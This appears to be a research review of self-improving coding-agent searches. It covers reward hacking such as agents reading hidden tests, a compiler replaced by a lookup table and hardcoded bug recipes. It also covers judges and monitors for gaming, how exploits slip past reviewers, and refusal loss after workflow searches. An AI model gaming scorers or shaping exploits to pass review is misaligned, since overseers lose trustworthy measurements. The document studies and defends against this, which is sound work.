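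This assumes that the hidden tests stay hidden. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited agents' runs on a range of benchmarks and found flaws of this general kind in 0 to 67 percent of runs, depending on the group. In one case from SWE-bench Pro, public commit information revealed the real fix, and in another the agent could read the hidden tests. A conference page from AI Engineer (2026) describes a similar problem at the company Weco AI, where a loosely designed interface leaked test data to an agent in 13 ways. A strict interface reduced reward hacking to zero in that run.

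### A perfect score and hardcoded bug types

Yu and colleagues got a false perfect score even with the scorer locked, because the search selected agents on visible tasks. The search set had 30 programming tasks, and the starting agent wrote code that both worked and withstood attack on 14 of them. A search that had access to the grader's raw errors and rejected a child agent only for a lower functional score reported 100 percent on every measure, although the code was insecure.

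In this benchmark, code counts as secure if it survives one known attack per task. Yu and colleagues do not explain how the code could block all 30 attacks and remain insecure. Most likely it stopped those attacks without fixing the underlying weaknesses, which a model could learn to do from detailed errors on the same 30 tasks. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks the model was optimising. They conclude that any acceptance rule, including their own, must be checked against held-out safety tests.

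Hidden tasks would have exposed fixes that worked only on those 30, but they might not have exposed a general trick for defeating this sort of attack. Someone still has to read what the winning agent did, even when the search selects on hidden tests.

The same study has a clearer case of memorisation. Yu and colleagues ran the published Darwin Gödel Machine code on this benchmark, with function and security combined into a single score. Several of the resulting candidates had assumptions about the search set's bugs written into them. One treated every task as an out-of-bounds read (a program reading past the end of its memory) reached through the code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another had a series of fixes that assumed an out-of-bounds write. A third always looked for a buffer allocated one unit too short. Each assumption was right often enough on the search set for the candidate to survive.

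On the search set, the selected agent's security score was 76.7 percent, 20 points above the starting agent's 56.7 percent. Both agents scored 46.7 percent on 30 tasks with unfamiliar types of bug and 66.7 percent on 30 new tasks with familiar types. The lack of improvement on familiar types is a little odd, because an agent that has memorised bug types should do better when they recur. Perhaps the recipes fitted something narrower, such as one route through one program. Luck may also have contributed, as 20 points is six tasks out of 30 and a single score on 30 tasks has a standard error of about nine points.

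Selecting on new tasks would have given these candidates no credit for their recipes, but selecting on visible tasks can still produce a system that generalizes. Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues' own system, also chose its winner on the search set alone. Its security rose by 36.6 points there and by 20.0 on unfamiliar bugs. They credit an editing step that replaces hardcoded details with more general methods. Search scores rose in both systems, so the held-out tasks were needed to show that only Harmony Harness had learned something general.

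### Measuring the gap with SpecBench

The examples from Harmony Harness come from a single study. *SpecBench*, which Weco AI published in May 2026, tries to measure how far scores on visible tests overstate scores on hidden tests across many programming tasks. It studies the programs that agents write rather than the design of the agents, but the selection problem is the same.

Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to build a system from a written specification. The visible tests check features one at a time. For a database, they try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets. The gap is

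Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests passed. An agent that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points.

In one run, the task was to write a C compiler. At one stage the search had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The search selected this table based on its visible score, since it passed 97 percent of the visible tests, but it passed none of the hidden ones. Selecting on the hidden tests would have kept the genuine compiler.

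The gap widens with the length of the task, which *SpecBench* measures by the number of lines in the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. (The abstract gives 28 and omits that the figure is for the 90th percentile.) The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Features can interact in many more ways in longer programs, and the visible tests cover few of these interactions. Still, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

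*SpecBench* calls the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. Its own review of the programs found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. An honest agent of limited ability would produce the same result, because combining features is harder than building them separately. The paper also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimised on *SpecBench*. It had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust a visible score, but it is weak evidence that an agent cheated.

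Showing the agent more tests isn't a reliable substitute for hiding some. When the researchers added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of this work, found that 73.8 percent of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench improved only the public score. It tested three models from late 2025 on 43 graphics-processor tasks and 10 algorithmic ones. On KernelBench, the public score was the speed of a kernel running alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used the kernel.

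The paper counts all these optimisations as hacking, including some that are honest work. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 2 percent of training time speeds up training by only about 1 percent, which timing noise can easily hide. The overall rates also pool five versions of the agent, four of which periodically reviewed their own work for signs of hacking. The version without these reviews had rates of 78.5 and 44.1 percent.

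On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public improvement and the share with a private one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 after 100. Genuine improvements seem to come early, while a longer search keeps finding changes that raise only the public score.

### How AIDE² selects research agents

Weco AI's AIDE² applies hidden selection to agent design itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, published in September 2026, describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate model, and keeps editing until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It sees a public score for each attempt and finally hands in one solution. The outer loop rewrites the research agent, and it judges each rewrite by a private score on data that the inner agent never sees. With T tasks,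 the grade of an agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r_private(x_t)

where x_t is the solution that the agent hands in for task t and r_private(x_t) is that solution's private score. The search runs each task several times, averages the results, and replaces the current agent only if the new one has a higher grade. The fixed budget prevents an agent from winning simply by spending more.

Hiding the private data guards against a research agent that picks solutions fitted to the public score. It offers less protection against a design fitted to the benchmark as a whole, because every candidate faces the same tasks. The outer-loop agent also reads the grades of all earlier candidates before it proposes a rewrite, and its reviewer can explore the files left by each evaluation. The outer-loop agent therefore sees private scores that are hidden from the agent under test, and these scores can become less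 reliable with repeated use, as with any selection set.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 candidates, including the starting agent. Seven rewrites were accepted, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent, which took two years to develop, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

Selecting on hidden tests changed which rewrites the search kept. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. A search that used the public score would probably have accepted them. Some of these disagreements between the public and hidden scores must be noise, since two imperfect measurements of similar agents will often rank them differently.

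Noise also makes the individual acceptances uncertain. Seven rewrites raised the grade by 0.075 in total, an average of about 0.011 each, and the paper describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. One or two of the seven could easily have been accepted by luck. The tests on other benchmarks are better evidence that the agent improved.

### Transfer to four other benchmarks

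The researchers tested the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. Three of them resemble the kinds of work in the selection tasks. These are ALE-Bench (programming-contest problems), MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) and FML-Bench (research code). The fourth, WeatherBench 2, is a different kind of work, in which the agents had to improve a physics-based forecasting model. The table gives each mean with its standard error. Higher is better except in the last column, which counts gamed results in a separate test.

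| Agent | ALE-Bench, contest performance | MLE-Bench, percentile | FML-Bench, improvement | WeatherBench 2, skill gain | Gamed kernel results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 21 of 38 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 15 of 38 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 12 of 38 |
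| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 15 of 38 |

The final agent beats the starting agent by more than two standard errors on all four benchmarks, and by more than seven on ALE-Bench. A design that had only memorised its selection tasks wouldn't do that. The evidence that the final agent beats the human-built agent is weaker. Its lead is clear on ALE-Bench and probably real on WeatherBench 2, though the WeatherBench 2 result comes from a single task run three times. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference is about one standard error or less.

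Most of the transferable gain came by step 47. The two rewrites accepted after that raised the private grade and helped on ALE-Bench, but made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks. The search may have been starting to overfit to the selection set, or returns may have been diminishing. The results on the four benchmarks are consistent with both explanations.

### The fall in the gaming rate

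The last column of the table comes from KernelBench, which was also outside the selection benchmark. Each agent made kernels run faster in isolation, and the researchers then used those kernels in training three kinds of model. A kernel counted as gamed if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed in training or lost over half of that speedup there. The test used 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, with three runs each.

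By this measure, the gaming rate fell from 55 percent (21 of 38 pairs) for the starting agent to 39 percent (15 pairs) at step 47 and 32 percent (12 pairs) at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39 percent (15 pairs).

The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive. If the pairs were independent, the difference of 24 percentage points would have a standard error of 11, giving a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 45 points. But the same kernel can appear in several training programs, so the pairs are probably not independent, and an interval that accounted for this may well include zero. All the agents worked on the same pairs, though, so a pair-by-pair comparison might be more precise. The final agent's advantage over the human-built one is only three pairs, far too few to show that it games less.

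The rate also counts all 38 pairs, including those where the agent failed to speed anything up. An agent that sped up fewer kernels would therefore look more honest, so the rate should be reported with the number of successful speedups. One possible cause of the fall is a reminder, which the search added to every prompt for writing code, that a private test would score the model's work, along with a request for robust solutions. The search also added a penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores, but this can't explain better choices on the benchmarks in the table, because replaying those runs showed that the penalty never changed which solution the agent picked.

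Weco AI builds and sells research agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents can improve themselves and become more honest in the process. It raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025, according to a profile from AI Engineer. The company also ran every test in the table, including those of its own production agent. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the paper openly reports noise and failed rewrites. But three pairs out of 38 would be weak evidence no matter who ran the tests, and it would help if an outside group repeated the gaming test with more kernels.

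### What the repaired scoring script implies

The step-85 agent also contained the patch that stopped a single failed case from crashing one task's private scoring script on all its cases. The agent called the patch "a narrow, low-risk intervention". According to the paper, AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it.

However, the fault could only lower scores, so an agent stood to gain by repairing it rather than exploiting it. The selection rule would have favoured the patch whether or not any model was trying to make the evaluation fair. A fault that raised scores would have been a better test of honesty, because reporting or repairing it would have meant giving up a higher score.

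The paper doesn't specify where the patch acted, and that determines whether the same access would have allowed tampering. The patch may have wrapped the submitted solution so that an error in one case no longer stopped the program. Every candidate has that much control over its own output, so such a patch would need no access to the scorer. But if the patch changed how the private script behaved while running, a similar one could have skipped the failing cases or counted them as passes. The outer loop would then have received a higher grade and accepted the rewrite, just as it accepted the repair.

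The patch may also account for part of the rise in the grade, since the same research ability would get a higher grade once the script stopped crashing. The four outside benchmarks didn't use the faulty script, so they don't have this problem.

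## Reviewing candidates for gaming before they reproduce

Some gamed candidates get past a locked scorer and hidden tests, so a person or a model has to check how a high score came about. This review should happen before the candidate becomes a parent. A review at the end can stop a team from publishing a gamed winner, but by then the search may have used much of its budget on copies of the same exploit.

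In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited searches that evolve programs for optimisation tasks. In one task, which was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput, the top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used this exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit. In most runs the researchers could instead use the best program that scheduled every transaction, but in three runs the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive, and they had to drop those runs.

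*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a luckier case. The researchers ran a search for better ways to discard data from a language model's working memory. The search found an apparently genuine program at iteration 1,073, but later dropped it and had moved to one that gamed the objective by iteration 1,264. The researchers went back and reported the earlier program.

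### From a score jump to exclusion

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, such as looking for a sudden rise in score. Some tasks have a known limit. When the task is to pack 26 circles into a unit square, the best results have radii that add up to about 2.636, so software can reject any score above 3. Agent benchmarks rarely have a limit below 100 percent, so the reviewer has to compare the jump with how much the parent's score varies between runs. A small exploit may cause no visible jump, which is a reason to review some candidates with ordinary scores too.

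Reviewing every candidate may be unnecessary. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid one so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. A search with an archive also uses weaker candidates as parents, so it would have to check more than those that beat the best score. It could review each candidate the first time it is selected as a parent, skipping the many that never reproduce.

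The reviewer should next read the code change and be able to explain how it helps the agent solve more tasks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), models that correctly identified gaming usually quoted specific code, such as a hardcoded answer or an error handler that silently passes, and compared it with what an honest solution would do. Shetty and Jain (2025) had a model apply a written rubric to attempts at speeding up real software. They found that up to 30 percent of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

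The run logs show what the agent did with the new code, but they can mislead a reviewer who has nothing else. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's log and the outcome, and asked whether the agent had gamed the task. The model missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. Logs don't show whether the agent's actions affected the score, so the reviewer also needs the scorer's source code and its record of how the result came about. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, cites 96 percent accuracy for BenchShield's own detector, which uses evidence from the testing system. He also cites the contrastive study, in which comparing runs side by side raised the best model's detection rate from 45 to 63 percent. In a search, the reviewer can usually compare a candidate's runs with its parent's, because both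 have attempted the same tasks.

If doubt remains, the reviewer can rerun the candidate, but repeating the same test may reproduce the same false score. In another task that Oved and colleagues audited, programs planned how to send data across a cloud network at low cost. The scorer took prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so a program could lower its calculated cost by listing false prices, and every rerun repeated the error. Only a comparison with the real network exposed the false prices. A useful rerun therefore changes the inputs or uses an independent scorer. Kezendirane undoes only the suspected manipulation and checks whether the score falls. For an agent design, the reviewer would revert the suspicious lines and score the candidate again.

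The last step is to exclude the gamed candidate from the parent pool and examine its relatives. The exploit may have begun several generations before anyone noticed it, so the reviewer has to trace it back to the first candidate that contains it, then check all of that candidate's descendants. A descendant that has lost the exploit can stay in the archive with a new score. The reviewer also has to check notes and memory files in the same way.

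Rules that bar flagged programs from reproducing can have gaps. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, a judge reads each program before it runs. If the judge detects gaming, the program gets a reward of −0.5 and never runs. Only programs with a positive reward can become parents, to be improved or combined with another program. However, a separate debugging step picks from programs with zero or negative rewards. If the archive stores flagged programs, this step could pick one, and the repaired version would need a new review.

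### Vesper's second agent

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, published in May 2026, describes Vesper, a search system that reviews candidates for gaming during the search. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents. Like most of the evidence on review, the experiments concern programs rather than agent designs.

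The task was circle packing, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run and two runs per setting. The reviewer was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the cheaper of the two models that wrote the candidates. In some runs, the agents writing candidates could also query a database of past attempts. The table shows the number of candidates and the flagging rate averaged over the two runs, and the best score from either run.

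| Writing model | Database of past attempts | Candidates, without and with review | Flagged | Best valid score, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452, 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599, 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 742, 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599, 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110, 101 | 0% | 2.63586, 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 90, 87 | 0% | 2.63598, 2.61232 |

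The paper does not separately report how many tokens the review used. With the stronger model, reviewed runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates from the same number of tokens, which is the best available estimate of the review's overhead.

The study did not compare the reviewer's decisions with human judgement, so the flagging rates can't be read as rates of gaming. In the last two rows, the same model wrote and reviewed the candidates, so the reviewer could have missed exploits that the writer also failed to recognise. The unreviewed runs with that model had no impossible scores either, which suggests it produced no crude exploits. Unreviewed runs with the stronger model reached scores above ten billion.

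The researchers conclude that review helped the stronger model, but the table doesn't show this for the final result. Once they had discarded every score above 3, the unreviewed runs did as well as the reviewed ones or better. Two runs per setting are too few to show that review did harm. False scores are unusually easy to remove afterwards in circle packing because the best possible score is roughly known, whereas a false 90 percent on an agent benchmark can be mistaken for a breakthrough.

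### A reviewer that sees only the code change

The reviewer in Harmony Harness checks for overfitting to the search tasks. Yu and colleagues give a model the difference between parent and child and the stated diagnosis that led to the edit. The model outputs a risk score between 0 and 1 and identifies what the edit may be overfitted to. The search rejects the child if the score exceeds a threshold. A numeric score, unlike a yes-or-no answer, lets the researchers adjust the threshold after testing the reviewer.

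Yu and colleagues withhold the failure logs from the reviewer because, they say, a reviewer that sees them ends up accepting everything. Suppose the parent failed on a bug in an image library, and the child has a special rule for that library. A reviewer that has seen the failure can justify the rule as a sensible repair, while one that hasn't is more likely to question why a general coding agent needs a rule for one library.

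Logs are still useful for review. In the same study, the researchers found the false perfect score by reading what the winning agent had done. One solution is to have two reviewers, one that judges the code change without the logs and another that reads the logs and the scorer's code. Neither should see the other's opinion before giving its own.

To test their reviewer, Yu and colleagues design an experiment with planted faults. They make copies of five real candidates that the search had accepted and add one edit to each copy. Some edits are faults, in three grades of subtlety, and others are harmless controls that look suspicious.

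| Type of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Visible in the text | A condition that lists the search tasks by name and handles them separately |
| Hidden in the structure | A rule for a combination of file type and crash type that occurs only in the search set |
| Hidden in the reasoning | Advice that is true of the search tasks' mix of bugs but false in general |
| Harmless control | A comment that names the benchmark above a generally useful check |

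The reviewer scores the originals and copies in random order, without knowing which is which. Each of the five candidates has 16 versions, one unedited and 15 with a different kind of edit, and the reviewer judges each version three times, for a total of 240 model calls. The first two types are overfitted by construction. For the other two, the researchers check whether the label is right by comparing the edit's effect on the search tasks with its effect on 60 held-out tasks. An overfitted edit should help only on the search tasks. The researchers also compare a reviewer from the proposing model's family with one from another family, and a reviewer that sees the diagnosis with one that doesn't.

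The paper describes this design but reports no detection rates, so readers can't tell how many planted faults the reviewer catches or how many harmless edits it rejects. Five candidates is also a small sample. Even if the reviewer caught a given fault in all five and flagged none of the originals, the exact two-sided version of the planned significance test would give a p-value of 0.06. Results for all faults at the same grade of subtlety would be more informative.

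### How EvilGenie compared judges with hidden tests

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports results for three ways of detecting gaming: failure on hidden tests, a model that judged the final solution, and an alarm for any change to the test files. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, to serve as the hidden tests. People reviewed the submissions that any of the three methods flagged.

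The judges did best. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors, while GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Every judge made mistakes on the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. The 308 submissions in this comparison included only 12 true cases, too few to rank the better judges. People did not read every unflagged submission, so an exploit that fooled every method would not be counted.

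Hidden tests gave a less reliable signal. Across the three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were gamed, three relied on shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Another three shortcut solutions passed every hidden test. The file alarm flagged one agent that had edited the test program, although its solution was correct. It also flagged five cases in which an agent deleted the test program after passing, apparently to tidy up.

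Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to the judges' detection of gaming in clear cases. Hidden tests are still useful for selection, because a candidate that has memorised the visible answers loses its advantage when the search ranks it by hidden ones, even if nobody identifies the trick. On the clearly specified problems, the only gamed submission to pass all the hidden tests was a correct solution from the agent that had edited the test program. Hidden tests also take little compute, and a persuasive comment in the code cannot influence them. They make a good first filter, and the judge can then help to explain why a candidate failed.

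The judges also had an easier job than a reviewer in an agent search, because each contest solution was a short program with one purpose. An agent design may contain thousands of lines that affect the result only through a model's behaviour. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger codebases.

### What AlphaEvolve's users encountered

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs against a scoring function that the user defines and the system cannot edit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 outside mathematicians who used it for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Gaming was a frequent problem. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length", so the scorer could get a false length even though its own code had not changed. Another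 user often "thought it was doing well" when it was cheating.

The developers added a critique agent that reads the experiment's set-up before the search begins. It looks for weaknesses the AlphaEvolve team identified during development, while a short test run shows the user initial results. Fixing a scorer at this stage is much less wasteful than stopping a search after several days, and it removes the exploit for every future candidate instead of excluding offending candidates one at a time.

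Bäuerle and colleagues describe the critique agent as effective against common exploits but acknowledge that there is limited evidence that such tools work. They report no comparison of searches with and without it, and new exploits still appeared regularly. The mathematicians often ran a short search, found a loophole, corrected the scorer and started again. They mostly judged candidates by looking at the resulting mathematical objects and pictures, since some programs were over a thousand lines long. The equivalent in an agent search would be to look at the finished work on a few tasks before reading the agent's code.

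### False alarms

Even a reviewer that is usually right can raise mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding samples. The best, Kimi K2.5, caught 87 percent of the gamed samples and flagged 4.7 percent of the honest ones. At those rates, in a search of 1,000 candidates where 0.5 percent game the score, it would catch about four of the five gamed candidates and flag 47 honest ones. If 8 percent gamed the score, as Vesper's lower flagging rate might suggest, it would catch about 70 of the 80 gamed candidates and flag 43 honest ones.

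*FrogNano* (2026) uses simple rules to flag suspicious runs, then tells a judge that most of them are innocent and that its job is to discard the false alarms. This suits a study meant to count gaming accurately. When excluding parents, however, missing an exploit is worse than raising a false alarm, because losing 5 percent of honest candidates does a search little harm, while a missed exploit can take over the archive. It is reasonable to exclude candidates on suspicion and have a person review only the flagged ones with unusually good scores, since one of those could be the best honest design of the run.

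### Shared blind spots and selection for passing review

If a reviewer misses an exploit because it doesn't recognise that kind of trick, it will probably miss the exploit in later generations too. Repeated reviews therefore offer less protection than independent ones would. With a miss rate of 13 percent, only about one exploit in 450 would escape three independent reviews of a parent, child and grandchild.

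Kezendirane found a blind spot of this sort. His agents had to reconcile a set of orders and were scored on the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. An agent could raise its score by adding easy orders to the list that were not part of the job. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had separated two known exploits from honest failures fairly well, usually described this action correctly but flagged none of the 25 cases in the main test. A smaller Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A simple program with two rules caught every known exploit but, by design, could not detect the new one. The contrastive study reports a similar error, in which models dismissed gamed solutions as poor engineering.

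Using the same model in several roles may make such gaps worse. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write and revise benchmarks, and did not let it build on any version that the judges rejected. This prevented the agent from succeeding just by writing impossible tasks. But one model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the benchmarks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmarks' quality. Li and colleagues also tested the finished benchmarks on outside models, which can reveal tasks that are hard only for Muse Spark. Adding a reviewer model from another developer would be useful, although different models can make the same mistakes.

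Even a good reviewer may become less reliable during a search. Once the reviewer can bar candidates from reproducing, the search also selects for passing review. The reviewer removes candidates with crude exploits, but candidates whose exploits look like ordinary improvements survive and pass them on. This will happen faster if the model that proposes changes can read the reviewer's reasons, because it can then revise a rejected change until it passes.

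A second reviewer whose opinions never affect the search would help to measure whether the first is still catching gaming. It could be a person who reads random samples of the candidates that passed the first review early and late in the run. If gaming is more common in the late sample, the first reviewer is probably catching less of it. The team should then repair the scorer, review the archive again and replace the first reviewer before continuing the search.

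## Measuring how search on task score changes safety

A candidate agent can pass every review for gaming and still be less safe than the agent it came from. It may be more likely to write malware when asked, or it may write code that passes the tests but has a security hole. Detecting this requires a separate safety test, and few studies have run one both before and after a search.

### How safety falls while the score stays honest

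Suppose an agent scans every software package before installing it. The scan takes 40 seconds and causes the agent to run out of time on 3 of 100 search tasks. A candidate without the scan solves three more tasks. If none of the 100 tasks involves a malicious package, the scan never raises the score, and the search keeps the faster candidate.

A safety check can disappear even if it doesn't lower the task score. If each edit has a 2 percent chance of breaking a check that no task exercises, a lineage has a 33 percent chance of losing that check over 20 edits.

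Yu and colleagues raise the relaxed check as a possibility but don't document a case. The available experiments mostly concern two other routes. One is a step that combines several answers. A model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next, and a step that picks the most complete answer will discard the refusal. The other is adding unvetted tools or notes. An agent saves a tool that worked on a harmless task to its library, then later uses it on a task where the tool's flaw matters.

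### Fewer refusals after a workflow search

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that drifts into harmful behaviour without anyone intending it. To test for it in workflows, they ran AFlow, a system that searches over workflows written as code. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the base model and took the search tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The search started from a workflow with a single step, which generated an answer, and ran for 20 iterations. The researchers gave the same 160 requests for malicious code to the starting workflow and to the workflow with the best HumanEval score.

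| Response to 160 harmful requests | Starting workflow | After the search | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 36.3% (58) | 5.6% (9) | 13.1% (21) |
| Completed harmfully | 54.4% (87) | 83.1% (133) | 77.5% (124) |

The fall in refusals is about seven times its standard error, so chance variation across the 160 requests can't explain it. But it comes from one search with one base model, and another AFlow run might have found a workflow that refused more often.

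The winning workflow looked harmless: it generated three answers independently, and a final step, the ensemble, chose among them. Shao and colleagues trace the loss to this step, which tended to select the more detailed answer. In their example, the ensemble chose an answer with working code to contact an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate the contact. The same preference makes sense on HumanEval, because a fuller solution is more likely to pass the tests.

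Arithmetic partly supports this explanation. If each attempt refuses 36.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble refuses only when all three attempts do, the workflow will refuse 4.8 percent of requests (0.363³). The observed figure was 5.6 percent. A majority vote would have lowered refusals only to about 30 percent, so the rule for combining answers matters more than the number of answers.

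The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. The researchers sampled answers at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers vary little, so three attempts at one request should usually agree. Other changes, such as new wording in the generating step, may therefore have contributed to the loss. Running one of the three generators alone on the same 160 requests would show how much of the loss came from the ensemble.

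The researchers added an instruction to the ensemble to pay attention to safety, which recovered 12 of the 49 lost refusals (last column of the table).

### Unvetted tools and notes

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write tools and save them for later. Each of 25 cases had two tasks. The first was harmless, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and the second was similar but risky, such as extracting an archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. In some cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in others the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could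 identify patients.

Agents that took tools from elsewhere did even worse. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to package them as tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 percent of the samples, partly because the instructions told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers asked for an explicit safety assessment, two of the models refused nearly 70 percent.

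*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, repeated both tests on eleven newer models. Unsafe reuse ranged from 24 to 56 percent, and the models accepted 82 to 95 percent of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut acceptance from 95.0 to 2.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro but only from 88.2 to 86.8 percent for Kimi K2. The effect of a safeguard in the agent design therefore depends heavily on the base model.

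Liu and colleagues report that every model scored zero on both measures before it began to evolve. This baseline is of limited use because the first measure counts only unsafe reuse of a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools always scores zero. A better control would give the second task to the same model without a tool library, because it might write equally unsafe code from scratch.

Notes from earlier work can also weaken refusals. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4 percent of the 160 malicious-code requests when it had no notes. When Shao and colleagues added strategies and memories that an agent had collected while fixing ordinary software bugs, refusals fell to 54.4 percent and harmful completions rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The weights were the same, so a base model's high refusal rate does not guarantee that designs built around it will refuse as often.

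The tool and notes experiments show what can happen once a design collects tools or notes, but they didn't select agents by score. A search on task score would keep either feature if it helped agents solve more tasks.

### Searching on functionality alone

Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of selection itself. They ran the search system Meta-Harness with feedback only on whether the code worked, and measured security separately. Agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects in SecRepoBench, and write complete web back ends in BaxBench. The table shows the change from the starting agent in percentage points.

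| Tasks | SecRepoBench, function | SecRepoBench, security | BaxBench, function | BaxBench, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | +6.6 | +3.3 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Held out, familiar kinds | 0.0 | −6.7 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Held out, unfamiliar kinds | 0.0 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |

Security rose slightly on the search tasks and fell on the unfamiliar ones. But each set has only 30 tasks (28 for BaxBench), so the 3.4-point fall is one task and the 7.1-point fall is two. Across all four held-out sets, the net loss is four tasks out of 116, or 3.4 points. The standard error is about 6.5 points if the scores before and after are independent.

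Yu and colleagues report each rate as the mean of three runs, which should reduce noise. But every SecRepoBench rate for an individual set of tasks is a whole number of tasks out of 30, which would be unusual if the runs differed.

The functional gains also mostly failed to carry over to held-out tasks, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a search makes an agent much better at its job. The researchers' reading of the agents' work is perhaps more useful than the numbers. An agent with only functional feedback tended to write plausible code, declare it finished and stop, without adding protections such as a check on the length of an input. In that case the search fails to improve security, which is a milder problem than making it worse.

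### A search that rewarded unsafe answers

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved designs in which several instances of a model work together. In the adversarial mode, the score rewarded both correct answers to reading-comprehension questions and unsafe answers to harmful prompts. The search produced designs with weak safety that did about as well on reading comprehension as the hand-made designs it started from.

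The model that wrote the designs was not told to make them unsafe, and the researchers present this mode as representing a developer who unknowingly uses a bad objective. The experiment shows that a capable design can also be unsafe, so a good task score doesn't guarantee safety. But because the selection rule still favored unsafe answers, the experiment can't show that searching for capability alone leads to such designs.

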